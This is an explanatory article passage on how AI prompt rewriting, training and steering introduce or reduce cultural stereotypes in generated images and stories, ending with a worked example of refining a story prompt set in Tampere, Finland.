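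The rewritten prompts for the United States were most similar to those written for no particular country. For Finland, the systems kept adding words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi for Mexico. The problem affects Western countries too. Prompts for Swiss and Nordic settings had the most repetitive vocabularies, and 77–96% of them contained at least one of ten stock words.

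The researchers then gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Only with the rewritten prompts did kangaroos become typical of the Australian pictures and pubs of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and dhotis by themselves, while the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The experiment used English prompts for only four countries, with a smaller test on Switzerland, and tested one company's rewriting.

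The method applies to text better than the figures do. A story app may also expand a parent's short request or attach hidden instructions to it. Its developer can generate stories from both the original and the expanded request and compare them. If stereotypes such as sombreros appear only with the expanded request, the expansion step is introducing them, and retraining the story model would be expensive and target the wrong component. But a chatbot that answers the parent directly has no expansion step to test. Image prompts also have to describe visible things, which favours costumes and landmarks, while an expanded story request can add a decision or a quarrel.

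In tests on one image model, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that rewriting also reduced stereotypes when the rewriter was given the specific stereotype to avoid. Rewriting helped much less when the rewriter had to look up the stereotype, because it often found a different one about the same subject. For text, this suggests writing "it isn't always winter in Finland" rather than "avoid stereotypes".

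### Training the model differently

Training is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to undo. It can overcorrect, as with Gemini's wartime soldiers, or damage what a model knows, as training for cross-lingual consistency did with Llama. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, describe one of the more elaborate attempts, which adds several components to an existing model:

1. The system separates the task in a text from explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and honorifics, and from subtler signals, such as tone and formality.
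2. Training pulls together the internal representations of texts from the same culture and pushes apart those from different cultures.
3. Specialised parts of the network process the combined signals. Some deal with how much people leave unsaid, some with how they relate to each other, and some with what they consider proper.
4. The system drafts an answer and infers a cultural identity from it. If this differs too much from the identity it had formed while reading, it revises that identity and tries again.

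CALM scored 89.1 out of 100 at recognising true statements about customs, below GPT-4's 93.1. It matched the hate speech judgments of people in five countries 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4. Removing the fourth step cut the score on customs by 3.8 points. Shen and colleagues credit the design, not the model's size, but size also mattered, since the same design scored 76.8 with a Qwen model a quarter as large.

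The four main tests measured recognition, and none required a story. The self-check also has a weakness that would matter more in fiction, because it compares the answer with the system's own representation of the culture. If that representation is a stereotype, the check will treat an unusual but believable character as an error, and CALM could, for example, revise a sarcastic Japanese grandmother to make her polite.

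Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, argue that developers should aim for *cultural reasoning*, which goes beyond knowledge of customs. They use the term for the ability to choose and justify an interpretation or action that depends on local norms, in a particular place and situation. In Luxembourg, for example, a family may speak Luxembourgish at home and deal with legal matters in French, so knowledge of the country's official languages isn't enough for a model to choose the right one.

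They list six signs of cultural reasoning: applying the right local procedure, explaining why an answer was adapted, reconciling two cultures' norms, acknowledging disagreement within a group, interpreting figurative language in context, and staying consistent when someone rephrases the question. These are useful to look for in a story, especially reconciling norms and acknowledging disagreement. But a response needs to show only one of the six to count as cultural reasoning, which is a low bar.

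The paper's proposed evaluation also falls short of its definition. People would check a model's descriptions of customs and turn the good ones into statements of values. Developers would train the model on those statements, then ask for descriptions again to see whether they had improved. This would show whether the model describes customs better, but the paper's main argument is that describing a custom and acting on it are different abilities. The paper reports no experiment.

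Fine-tuning on chosen books has had the clearest effect on prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of 200–450 words. Three chatbots did the same task from a prompt containing 20 sample passages. When the writers blindly compared each other's passages with the chatbots', they preferred the human passage 83% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the judges preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) attributes this change to fine-tuning, which removed habits such as packing the text with clichés.

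That is promising, since cliché was one of the faults Indian readers marked in TALES. But every prompt described what should happen in the passage, so the models never had to invent a plot. The judges were in the United States and Britain, and nobody asked Nigerian readers whether the imitation of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie felt like Nigeria. Even a perfect imitation would give one novelist's view of the country. A developer who fine-tunes on a few authors should test the model on places they never wrote about, because those authors' voices may become its new default.

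### Whether the gains reach stories

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, quizzes and requests for advice, so it's reasonable to doubt how far it applies to stories. Eren and colleagues caution that a better position on the map of values doesn't necessarily mean more suitable open-ended writing. A survey question, like the quizzes in TALES, points the model to what matters, while a request for a story about a school trip leaves the model to decide whether religion comes up and whether anyone rolls their eyes.

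There is some evidence that corrections can affect open-ended writing as well as multiple-choice answers. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tests a method that adds a pattern linked with a culture to the model's internal numbers while it writes. With a small Gemma model, combining this method with a prompt that named the culture beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons for faithfulness and 59% for the rarity of the details. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

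The other objection is that a correction can produce caricature. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that naming a culture in the prompt localised answers more than steering did, but the steered answers were less stereotypical and more varied. A developer who compared the two methods only by how much they localised answers would have chosen the one that gave more stereotypical answers.

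Accurate statistics can still produce caricature. Suppose that 80% of people in a country share each of ten habits, and that having one habit doesn't make another more likely. A model that always chooses the majority habit matches what most people do in each case, but only about 11% of people have all ten (0.8^10). If every character in every story has all ten, readers will recognise each habit, but the characters will be unlike most people they know.

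This is a good argument for measuring variety after any correction, but a weaker one for leaving the model uncorrected, because the default stories also have their own typical characters.

### One prompt in six stages

In this invented example, a teacher in Tampere, Finland, wants an English story for ten-year-olds who are learning the language. Many Finnish blocks of flats hold a spring yard-cleaning day, or *talkoot*, when the residents rake leaves and then have coffee and sausages. Nobody has to come, but people may notice who doesn't. Each stage keeps the earlier text except where the table shows a change.

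| Stage | Change to the prompt | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write a 500-word story about neighbours for ten-year-olds." | Generate 50 stories in separate conversations, and record the names, settings and endings |
| 2 | Add "Set it in Finland." | Count the snow, saunas and forests; put the old names back and see whether anything else has to change |
| 3 | Replace "Set it in Finland" with "It is a Saturday in May, and the residents of a block of flats in Tampere are raking the yard. Aino notices that Mr Virtanen hasn't come down." | Ask several people who have lived in such buildings what is wrong and what is missing |
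| 4 | Add "First list what these neighbours expect of each other and what they disagree about. Don't guess anyone's religion or origins from a name." | Have the same people cross out anything untrue; look for characters who explain the *talkoot* to each other |
| 5 | Ask for plot ideas in Finnish and in English, and add the best one to the prompt | Look up any custom that appears in only one language's ideas |
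| 6 | Add "Aino's parents disagree about whether he should have come, and the story doesn't settle it." | Generate 50 more stories, and compare their characters and endings with those from stage 1 |

Caricature is most likely in the second stage, because the model has only the word "Finland" to work with. The third stage gives it a situation that could go several ways, since Mr Virtanen might be ill, working nights, or still angry about last year's argument over the bicycle shed. Once the stories pass the checks, the teacher can skip the remaining stages.

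If 40 of the last 50 stories still end with Mr Virtanen coming down for a sausage and making friends with everyone, the prompt has changed the setting but not the plot. The teacher can write the ending herself. A developer who sees the same ending in stories for many other places has reason to consider training the model.
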